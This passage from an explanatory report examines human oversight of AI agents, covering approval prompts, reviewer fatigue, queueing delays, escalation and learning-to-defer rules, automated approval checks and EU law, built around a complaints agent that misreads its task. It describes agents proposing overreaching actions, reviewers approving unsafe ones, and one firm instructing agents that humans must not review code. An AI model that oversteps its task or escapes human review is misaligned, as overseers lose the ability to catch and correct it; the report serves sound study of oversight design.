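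The first group blocked 60% of the overreaching actions, the second 54% and the third only 40%. Participants in the third group had chosen "ask" as their rule 114 times out of 140, so they still had to make those decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Some participants in the third group were not randomly assigned to it. The session also lasted only about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to develop, so the experiment can't show how fewer prompts would affect someone who faces 200 a day.

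Changing the appearance of each prompt is meant to counter habituation, and tests of security warnings support the approach. *APOLLO* (2024), a paper on a tool for detecting phishing emails, reports that warnings that vary in look or content resist habituation significantly better than fixed ones, though its creators knew of no browser or email program that used them against phishing. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, cautions that varied warnings eventually lose their effect too. Changing a prompt's appearance also adds no information, so a colourful new prompt for "python3 setup.py" would still show the clerk nothing about the code inside.

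Designers can also slow people down. *SoK* describes an experiment in which people had to wait a few seconds before they could open a link in an email, and fewer of them fell for phishing. A five-second wait on each of the clerk's 200 requests would take about 17 minutes a day, and it might not help her find the bad one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts to help people find rare targets, and forcing slower responses was among the six that failed. The wait may have helped with phishing because people can often recognize a suspicious link if they stop to read it, whereas a delay doesn't refocus someone whose mind has wandered. People may also resent the extra effort. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), a randomized experiment, participants were more likely to find the process burdensome when it forced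 them to spend longer on a privacy policy.

The one attempt that helped people find rare targets gave them bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors among an agent's outputs and giving reviewers a break or retraining if they miss them. Planted errors would measure the clerk's attention, as the dangerous command did in Anthropic's trial, but they may not improve it much. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting extra test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

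The remedy with the most direct test on agents is to give reviewers better information. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
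| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last interface would show the user's instruction to send only totals beside a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer would have to notice the conflict themselves.

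Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organizing it reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The statement didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the statement. In practice, a monitor would have to work out the consequence first, and the researchers' monitor detected 89% of 120 violations.

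This evidence addresses missing context but not habituation or rarity, because the volunteers made only a dozen decisions and half of the requests were bad. With consequence statements, the clerk's 200 daily requests would take her nearly two hours at 33 seconds each, compared with 54 minutes with the short descriptions. She might start skimming the consequence statements as well if she had that much to read.

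Users can prevent some requests by stating the limits at the start. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the original instructions, the automated checks missed 8–26% of the 132 actions that had broken unstated rules, down from 67–92%. When the agents redid the tasks with the rules in place, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers derived the rules from the answer key, and a real user may not think of every limit beforehand. But the clerk could easily write "never send customers' details outside the firm" in the agent's standing instructions, and the agent might then never make request 163.

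## When the person becomes the bottleneck

Most ways of getting the clerk to review more carefully also slow her down. If the agent has to wait for her approval, it slows down too. The delay can be far longer than the time she spends on a request, because each request also waits for the ones ahead of it.

### How the wait grows

Suppose the clerk opens the complaint and the repair records before she approves a flag, which takes her two minutes on average. She can handle 30 requests an hour. If 24 arrive, she has 12 minutes an hour to spare, but the requests don't arrive evenly. When three come in together, the third has to wait for the first two. In the simplest model of a queue with one reviewer, the mean time from a request's arrival to the decision is

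mean time = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the rate at which she handles requests and λ is the rate at which they arrive.

| Requests per hour (λ) | Share of her time in use | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 40 minutes |
| 29.4 | 98% | 100 minutes |

Going from 24 requests an hour to 28.5 adds 19% to her work but quadruples the delay.

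The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that she takes them in order, and that her review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The predicted wait is a long-run average that a queue at 95% load takes days to reach, so she would see shorter waits if she started each morning with an empty queue. Bursts of requests would make the waits longer.

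Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for any mix of review times:

wait before review = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

Here ρ is the share of her time spent reviewing, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. In the simple model c² is 1, which gives a wait of 38 minutes at 95% load, plus two minutes for the review. If every review took exactly two minutes, the wait would be 19 minutes. If instead 19 requests in 20 took one minute and the other took 21, the mean would still be two minutes, but the wait would rise to 109 minutes.

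Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI often produces this pattern, because its quick drafts usually need only a short check, but some errors are missed and take a long time to repair later. Even short repairs add to the load. If one in ten of the clerk's decisions came back for another review, the mean total time at 24 requests an hour would double from 10 minutes to 20. In their model, a reviewer with a long queue also does best to check fewer drafts, because every minute spent on one delays all the others. Some hurried approval may therefore be a sensible response to the queue and have little to do with fatigue.

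The clerk could not review every complaint this way. At two minutes each, 2,000 complaints would take about 67 hours. In an eight-hour day she would review 240 and leave 1,760 for the next day, when another 2,000 would arrive. The formula gives no average wait here because the queue would keep growing.

### How many agents one person can manage

The firm may also want the clerk to supervise several agents, each with a different job. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can run "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gives a formula for it based on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right.

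fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of the clerk's time, she can manage six agents (1 + 20/4). While one agent works alone, she spends four minutes with each of the other five, and then the first needs her again.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the agents need the clerk one at a time and that she can switch between them instantly. In practice, she has to remember what each agent was doing and what she last told it. If this adds two minutes to each interaction, she can manage only about four agents. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this effort limits fan-out more than anything else, and expect it to grow with the number of robots.

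Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that machines spend waiting for the person:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

An average wait of four minutes reduces the clerk's six agents to 3.5. Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. A drone waited 35 seconds on average when the operator was busy with another one, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that it needed help. Most of the lost time therefore came from poor situation awareness. Situation awareness is a person's current grasp of what the system is doing, why, and what will happen next.

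Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36–67%. The drop was smallest for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The clerk would reach 70% at 21 requests an hour.

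In a newer test, reported in *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones on building inspections. They kept a good grasp of the mission with five to ten drones, but with more they mostly reacted to problems. Some office workers already run comparable numbers of agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that 28.6% of users of the coding agent Codex inside OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point during the study. That figure doesn't measure how many agents people direct well.

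Neglect time is also harder to measure for an agent that interprets text. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that seems to be doing well because it is moving quickly toward its target, but it is wandering into a dead end and will have to turn back. The complaints agent could work all day without asking for help while leaving out every near miss. If the firm measured neglect time by how rarely the agent asks for help, it would give the clerk too many agents to supervise.

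### Review queues in software

The best evidence on review delays comes from software teams, where programmers submit code changes as pull requests. Someone usually reviews each one before it is merged into the product.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

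Delays were already long before the increase, and they grew with it. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile, the time that the slowest tenth of merged pull requests exceeded. It rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 for pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer, and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because the company kept up by putting fewer of them through careful review. The share with a written human comment dropped from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

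These are direct measurements of one company, but AI may not have caused the whole change. After the goal was set, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This comparison is more clearly a correlation, because the labelled changes may have been harder. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but defects can take longer to appear.

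The cause is harder to identify in larger datasets. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports 2025 figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their review time was 91% longer. But their pull requests were also 154% larger, so reviewers had more to read, and the teams may have differed in other ways. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers reported more pressure from the volume of AI-written pull requests, and 26% called low-effort ones from newcomers a major problem.

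Average waiting times can also hide how long work waits for a person to review it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 58% of merged pull requests from agents were merged within six minutes, while those that received any review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. A team could therefore lower its average delay by reviewing fewer pull requests.

### Company figures on fewer interruptions

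AI companies report large gains from involving people less. Lopopolo says that as Codex wrote more of his OpenAI team's code, "our bottleneck became human QA capacity", meaning people's capacity to check quality. The team merged an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. It stopped requiring human review and gave nearly all of the reviewing to other agents. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the company StrongDM went further and instructed its agents that humans must not review code.

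Auto mode is an automated check that replaced most of Claude Code's permission requests. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also says that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, the people using it ship about 25% more pull requests.

The ninefold figure is believable, since removing most of the prompts necessarily lengthens the time between them. It doesn't show how much sooner the work was finished or whether it was right. The 25% figure comes closer to measuring output, but Anthropic did not assign users to auto mode at random, and people who already produced more code may have been more eager to use it. A pull request also counts toward the total whether or not it does what its author wanted. He et al. found a similar problem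 at the company they studied, where the count of merged pull requests showed the speedup but not the decline in human review.

### An idle hour and a wasted hour

Waiting less for a person can also leave a mistake uncorrected for longer. Lopopolo justifies his team's approach by arguing that when agents produce far more than people can check, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the approach would be irresponsible where output is low. His team was building a test version of a product and could repair bad code with another pull request, but the appliance firm can't undo a scald.

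Suppose each hour of delay costs the firm $20, and finding and undoing an hour of wrong work costs another $60. If the agent sits idle for an hour, the firm loses $20. If it spends the hour on a misreading, the firm loses $80, because the work is an hour late and someone also has to clean up. With a chance p that the agent's reading is wrong, going on costs 80p on average, so it is cheaper than waiting when

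p < 20/80 = 25%

That assumes someone would notice the mistake after an hour. If the clerk would answer within an hour, but nobody would notice a misreading until the agent had worked for eight, carrying on would cost 8 × 80p = 640p. Waiting would be cheaper unless p was below about 3%. The agent therefore needs to be surer before it carries on when a mistake could go unnoticed for longer.

Work an agent does while waiting for a person's answer is rarely all useful or all wasted. The complaints agent handles about 250 complaints an hour, so an idle hour delays all of them, perhaps including a report of a fire. If it spends that hour flagging only injuries, it leaves out about five near misses, but the injuries still reach the safety team on time. The firm would lose more by stopping the agent than by letting it flag injuries while it waits for an answer about near misses.

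### Adding reviewers or limiting the work

If the clerk receives 28.5 requests an hour, adding a second clerk to the same queue would cut the mean time to a decision from 40 minutes to under three. If the number of requests also doubled, decisions would take 40 minutes on average with a separate queue of 28.5 requests an hour for each clerk, but about 21 minutes with a shared queue, because neither clerk would sit idle while the other had a backlog.

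The firm would still need at least nine clerks to keep up with 2,000 two-minute reviews in an eight-hour day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that hiring adds capacity linearly at best, while the amount to review can grow at a compound rate. New reviewers also have to know the work. If only one engineer can judge whether a scorched cable is dangerous, hiring more clerks won't shorten her queue.

Automated reviewers are easier to add than human ones. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that they typically began reviewing within one to five minutes. But a quick first review may do little to speed up the final decision. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), review by GitHub's Copilot was associated with only about a 4% higher rate of merging. For bot-written pull requests, it was associated with a 21.5% lower rate.

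Automated review can still find real problems. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud, and that 46% of those comments led to a change. They tuned the reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, which made it miss more errors, and they warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. An automated reviewer may also repeat the agent's misreading if it has only the same unclear instruction.

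The firm could instead limit how much the agents send. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when it is exceeded, slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Holding the clerk's requests to 24 an hour would keep her mean delay at 10 minutes, though the paused work would still wait outside her queue. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, compares the expected wait for review with the time in which an action can still be undone. If nobody can review the action within that time, the system refuses it by default. This prevents damage, but in an understaffed firm it would also block a lot of useful work.

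### Smaller pieces of work

A large piece of work delays everything queued behind it. At 80% load, the simple model gives a mean time of 100 minutes if the average review takes 20 minutes, but only 10 minutes if the agent divides the same work into pieces that take an average of two minutes to review and submits each one as it finishes. The clerk would also see a misreading sooner, before the agent had applied it to the rest of the day's complaints.

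But every piece takes a fixed amount of extra time, since she has to remember the task and open the right records. If that adds one minute to each two-minute piece, 24 pieces an hour become 72 minutes of work, and the queue keeps growing. Very small pieces can also hide the problem, because each flag looks reasonable by itself, even when a list of 50 with no near misses might make her suspicious. The pieces should be large enough to show how the agent is reading the complaints, and the first one should come early.

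AI seems to be pushing software teams toward larger pull requests. In a study by He and colleagues of one company, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

### Reviewing later, and working in the meantime

With asynchronous review, the agent keeps working and the person reviews its work when she has time. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, whose agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. His team uses such runs for tasks with a clear numerical measure of success, so the agent can measure whether its changes help. The complaints agent has no such measure, because the number of flags doesn't show whether they are the right ones. If it misread its task at the start of a similar run, it could work on the wrong thing for seven hours.

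Asynchronous review therefore suits work that people can still undo by the time they review it. The clerk can review requests in one session instead of stopping for each one, but she has just as much to read. If work arrives faster than she can review it, the backlog grows, and it may go unnoticed because the agent never stops. With a 40-minute queue, the agent keeps working instead of sitting idle, but a misreading can affect another 40 minutes of work before she reviews it.

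An agent can avoid both kinds of waste by doing only the work that doesn't depend on the pending answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent can search old records for the missing fact, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. It can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

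An agent should sometimes ask a question sooner when it has other work to do. In one example, a purchasing agent doesn't know how long the manager will wait for delivery. If it still has suppliers' costs to calculate, it should ask at once and calculate them while it waits for a reply. If it has nothing else to do, it should search earlier orders for the answer before asking. So the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

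The best order for answering questions also depends on who else is waiting. Suppose agent A has an urgent question and a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records, while agent B has a less urgent question and only a 10% chance. If no one else is waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third agent has a question that only the person can answer, she should start with B and let A search, because A will probably find its answer and leave her free to help the third agent.

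Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other by needing the same person. In 864 simulated cases, it cut the total penalty for delay, searching and interruptions by an average of 18–31% compared with three simple rules for when to ask. In tests with real language models on purchasing tasks, it cut the penalty by an average of 11% compared with a version that ignored the sharing, when the person was rarely available and searching carried a high penalty. That average covers only ten sets of tasks, and the results varied widely among them. When the person was always available, the method made little or no difference.

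The model assumes that every answer is correct and that an agent never acts on a guess, so its agents can lose time but never work on the wrong task. A firm that used the method would still have to weigh the cost of redoing work and know which parts of a task don't depend on the answer.

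## Choosing which decisions reach a person

If the clerk can't keep up with the queue, the firm can use escalation, in which the system sends her only selected decisions and settles the rest automatically. Forty decisions a day would take her 80 minutes, and how much she achieves in that time depends on which 40 she sees.

### Consequence, reversibility and ambiguity

The simplest escalation rules are based on the decision itself: how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the right answer is unclear.

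| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Can the firm undo it? | Is the answer unclear? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the repair records | Almost none | Nothing to undo | No | The agent |
| Mark a complaint as a duplicate | Small | Yes | Sometimes | The agent |
| Email a safety warning to 5,000 customers | Large | No | Sometimes | The clerk |
| Leave out a complaint about a strange smell from a new heater | Possibly large | Yes, if someone notices in time | Yes | The clerk or an engineer |

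Consequence and reversibility are hard to separate, because a mistake that someone can quickly undo usually does little harm. Anthropic combined them in a ten-point scale for grading its coding agent's actions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

Reversibility can also be misleading, because even a mistake that would take one click to correct will remain if nobody notices it. The firm can flag the heater complaint next week as easily as today, but only if somebody finds out that the agent left it out.

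These rules are easy to set up because they require almost no knowledge of the person. But they may send the clerk a question about wiring that she can't answer any better than the agent can.

### Who is more likely to be right

Learning to defer is a method that compares the system with the person. The system estimates how likely each of them is to be right about a case, then gives the case to whichever has the better chance. As *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains, this differs from a system that simply abstains when it is unsure, because learning to defer usually includes an explicit model of the person's performance. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard rule:

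defer if P(the person is right) ≥ P(the system is right)

Suppose the firm has measured how often the agent and the clerk are right about three kinds of complaint:

| Kind of complaint | Agent | Clerk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loose or broken part | 80% | 95% | The clerk |
| A serial number from the faulty batch | 99% | 96% | The agent |
| A technical description of the wiring | 60% | 55% | The agent |

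A rule based on ambiguity would send the wiring complaints to the clerk because the agent is very unsure about them. Learning to defer would leave them with the agent because the clerk would do slightly worse. If an engineer is right about them 90% of the time, the system should send them to him.

To learn this rule, the system needs past cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer. It trains on them with "defer" added to the usual categories, so the complaints agent would choose between "safety", "not safety" and "defer". Training always rewards the correct category, and also rewards "defer" on cases that the person got right. In use, the system picks the option with the highest score.

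The method needs correct answers, which limits where it works. Later tests can often settle whether an X-ray showed a disease. But if the question is what the firm means by "safety problem", the clerk's judgment may be the only standard. She would then be right by definition, and the rule would send her every case.

The basic rule also treats her time as free. If she is right 95% of the time and the agent 94%, every such case goes to her, however many are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, correct this by including the queue. In their model, a system should defer when

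expected cost of an error > cost of the review + cost of the extra congestion

Suppose a wrong decision takes 60 minutes to fix and the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong, so deciding alone loses 6 minutes on average. A review takes 2 minutes. If nobody is waiting, the agent should send the case to the clerk. If the queue is long and one more case would delay the others by 5 minutes, the review takes 7 minutes in total, and the agent should decide by itself. The agent would therefore treat the same complaint differently depending on the queue. That is reasonable for a scratched kettle but hard to defend for a possible fire, so the firm has to count a missed fire as enough lost minutes that no ordinary queue outweighs it.

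A system that learns while it works gets feedback only on the cases it sends to a person. If it starts out overconfident about heaters, it will stop sending heater complaints, and nobody will correct it. Saketos and colleagues propose a method that avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of the system's accuracy on any type of case where people have reviewed few examples. The system then sends more cases at first and fewer once there is evidence that it handles them well.

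Their model assumes that the human experts are always right. For the clerk, this would mean her 200th decision of the day is as good as her first.

### A reviewer who gets tired

People's accuracy can change within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. This comparison can't show that tiredness caused the difference, but the difference is large enough to affect which cases a system should send to a person.

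*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes that a person's accuracy changes with the number of cases they have handled, rising as they settle in and then declining. Mou and colleagues instead let the system learn each person's pattern from past sessions and update it from recent results. On an image-sorting task, this raised the combined accuracy of system and person by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. The people were simulated from the records of three real annotators. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest could be due to chance. In a chest X-ray test, they exaggerated the simulated radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to compare, so the larger gains there are weak evidence of what would happen in real hospitals.

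In the image task, nearly all of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern. Withholding the recent results lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. If the clerk is reliably worse before lunch, the firm could get most of the benefit from a timetable. Recent results matter more when she departs from her pattern, but a system that has stopped sending her cases has no new results to show whether she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her a case occasionally to check. They also warn that a manager could use these records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for the deferral decision.

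Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea of a tiring reviewer to the approval of an agent's actions. He gives the chance that the reviewer makes the right decision as

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 70% at the 40th and 50% at the 50th. It reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

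Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and evenly spread. If the clerk reviews them all, her average reliability is 56%, so she catches 5.6 of the dangerous ones on average. If the system sends her only 40, including nine of the dangerous ones, her average reliability is 94% and she catches about 8.5. She catches more dangerous actions with less than half the work, even though one never reaches her.

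| Arrangement | Dangerous actions reviewed | Average reliability | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |
| A good selection of 40 | 9 | 94% | 8.5 |
| A random selection of 40 | 4 | 94% | 3.8 |
| All 100, split between two people | 10 | 87% | 8.7 |

The random selection does worse than reviewing everything, even though the clerk is fresher. Reviewing 40 actions beats a full review only if those 40 include at least six of the ten dangerous ones. Adding a second reviewer would do slightly better than the good selection and wouldn't require predicting which actions are dangerous, but it would take two and a half times as many reviews.

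In this model, reviewing an action never makes that action less safe, but reviewing harmless actions can use up the clerk's attention before a dangerous one arrives. If the actions can wait, the agent could send the riskiest first and let her continue as long as she has time. Reviewing the good selection first and then the other 60 would catch 8.8 of the ten. But an agent mid-task often can't propose its next action until it has the result of the last one.

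Turan tested the model on 125 coding actions that he had chosen for their difficulty and labelled himself. A language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, and he varied the score above which an action went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
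| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds. Two-thirds is not a useful target for other work, though, because 83 of the 125 actions in Turan's set needed approval or blocking. Dangerous actions are probably much rarer in most real jobs, so the best share to escalate would probably be lower. The risk scores were also poor, so the system had to escalate nearly every safe action to catch every dangerous one.

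More importantly, Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. He set the capacity, the rate of decline and the 20% floor, and he acknowledges that the result follows directly from a reviewer who tires in this way. His fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, whereas the testers in Anthropic's trial blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. His simulated reviewer also never recovers, although one study that Mou and colleagues drew on found that radiology residents partly recovered after a midday break. The model shows that more review can make a system less safe, but it doesn't establish when this happens with real people. The firm could estimate the clerk's own curve by planting known bad requests early and late in her day.

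Even the labels are debatable. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions in the roles of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less, but a firm has to decide how much risk it accepts before it can say which actions should reach the clerk.

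### Predicting what the person would decide

A system can estimate what a person would say, rather than whether they would be right. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant could share for tasks such as booking a trip or filing a tax return. Participants could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only. A model then predicted each participant's answers from their own earlier choices and those of people with similar preferences.

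The system was right 85.1% of the time. On the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest automating only these confident predictions and leaving the rest to the user. If these rates held for the clerk's 200 daily requests, the system would settle about 52, get three of them wrong, and send her the other 148.

The model needed some history of a person's answers to be useful. Without any, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below the 69% that granting every request would have achieved, though it did refuse some of the requests people wanted refused. With a person's answers to one to four earlier queries, its accuracy was 77.7%. Even with the full history, it granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

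These figures probably overstate how well the method would do in ordinary use. The researchers tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, but more than half of the participants' answers applied to a single occasion. People who want to decide each time are presumably harder to predict. The model also did badly on some of the most sensitive data. Its accuracy was 59% for payment details, because people disagreed about sharing them.

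An accurate prediction can also reproduce a bad decision. Participants who mistakenly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data shared it about 78% of the time. A system that learned from the clerk's day of reflexive approvals would correctly predict that she would approve sending out 300 customers' addresses. To learn what she wants, it would need decisions she made while fresh and paying attention.

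### Automated approval in real use

AI companies have already moved many approval decisions from users to automated checks. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's coding agent Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with such a check than with manual approval.

Evidence about harm is scarcer. The best available figures are still Anthropic's for flagged sessions. In those sessions, serious unrequested harm, rated at least 7 on the company's ten-point scale, was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with automated approval (2.4%). Harm was also more common with manual approval at every other severity level the company tested.

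However, Anthropic did not report how often it flagged each kind of session. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, making automated approval slightly worse. If it flagged both at the same rate, automated approval would be much better. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

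The figures are therefore encouraging but don't show which arrangement is safer overall. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Automation also shifts some of the oversight work to whoever has to verify the automated checks. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, warns that as AI developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself.

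### Harmless steps that rest on a misreading

An escalation rule based on risk would send the clerk the request about the 300 addresses but none of the 40 near misses, because each step the agent takes in passing over a complaint is harmless. The agent takes the same steps with the roughly 1,900 complaints it rightly leaves out, so if the firm lowered the risk threshold enough to catch the near misses, the clerk would again have to review nearly everything.

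The harm becomes visible only when someone adds up the steps. Suppose one in 1,000 omitted near misses leads to an injury that a report would have prevented. The risk from any single omission is negligible, but at 40 omissions a day the firm can expect such an injury about every 25 working days. All of these injuries result from one decision, to read "safety problem" as "injury". Turan notes that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even when each action is safe, and leaves that problem to future work. A misreading is even harder to detect, because the whole sequence looks sensible to anyone who reads the task the same way.

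Escalation therefore needs some triggers that depend on how the agent is interpreting its task, such as a change of goal, even when its next step looks safe. The agent may start out looking for safety problems, then find that the firm's reporting form has a box for injuries and look only for complaints that fit the box. If it restates its goal in one sentence every few hundred complaints, the clerk can take a few seconds to compare the latest version with the plan she approved.

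The agent should also send her conflicting evidence when it can't explain the conflict. If a customer says that a toaster caught fire and a technician's record for the same toaster says "no fault found", the agent has to decide which source to believe. It will probably apply the same preference to every later conflict, so her answer is useful well beyond this one complaint.

The third trigger is a new kind of case. None of the clerk's examples covers a heater with a strange smell, so the agent has to extend a rule that she wrote for kettles and toasters. The cautious estimates that Saketos and colleagues use also support having a system ask sooner when it has little evidence that it handles a kind of case well.

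The triggers could easily overwhelm her if each complaint produced its own request. If they applied to 2% of complaints, she would receive 40 requests a day, which would take her 80 minutes. But many would raise the same question. If the agent grouped 30 complaints about heater smells and showed her two typical ones, she could decide all 30 at once. Five groups a day at four minutes each would take 20 minutes.

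An agent that is confidently wrong may not notice that its goal has changed or that a case is new, so the firm shouldn't rely on the agent alone to detect either. Ordinary software can check whether a product appears in the clerk's examples, or whether a repair record contradicts a complaint's category. The clerk should also keep reading a few randomly chosen complaints each day, so that the system still gets feedback when it stops deferring to her. None of the studies in this section tested such checks, so the firm would have to find out how many misreadings they catch and how much of her time they take.

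### What the law reserves for people

For some decisions, the law limits the firm's choice about whether to involve a person. The two main European rules are Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the design of high-risk AI systems, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers automated decisions about individuals. As of December 2026, only the GDPR's rule applies.

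Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with the 2026 amendments, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The people in charge must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor how it runs
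- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure

Most of this describes a person on the loop. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision, so a firm could comply while escalating only some of them. However, for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

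The EU AI Act is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the implications. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but awareness alone may not change much, since developers who knew of problems with agents were no more careful about approving actions than those who did not.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and rating people's credit among high-risk uses. The rules will apply to these and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to missing technical standards, most of which are still in development. The complaints agent probably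 falls outside these categories because it sorts reports about products and doesn't decide what happens to a person.

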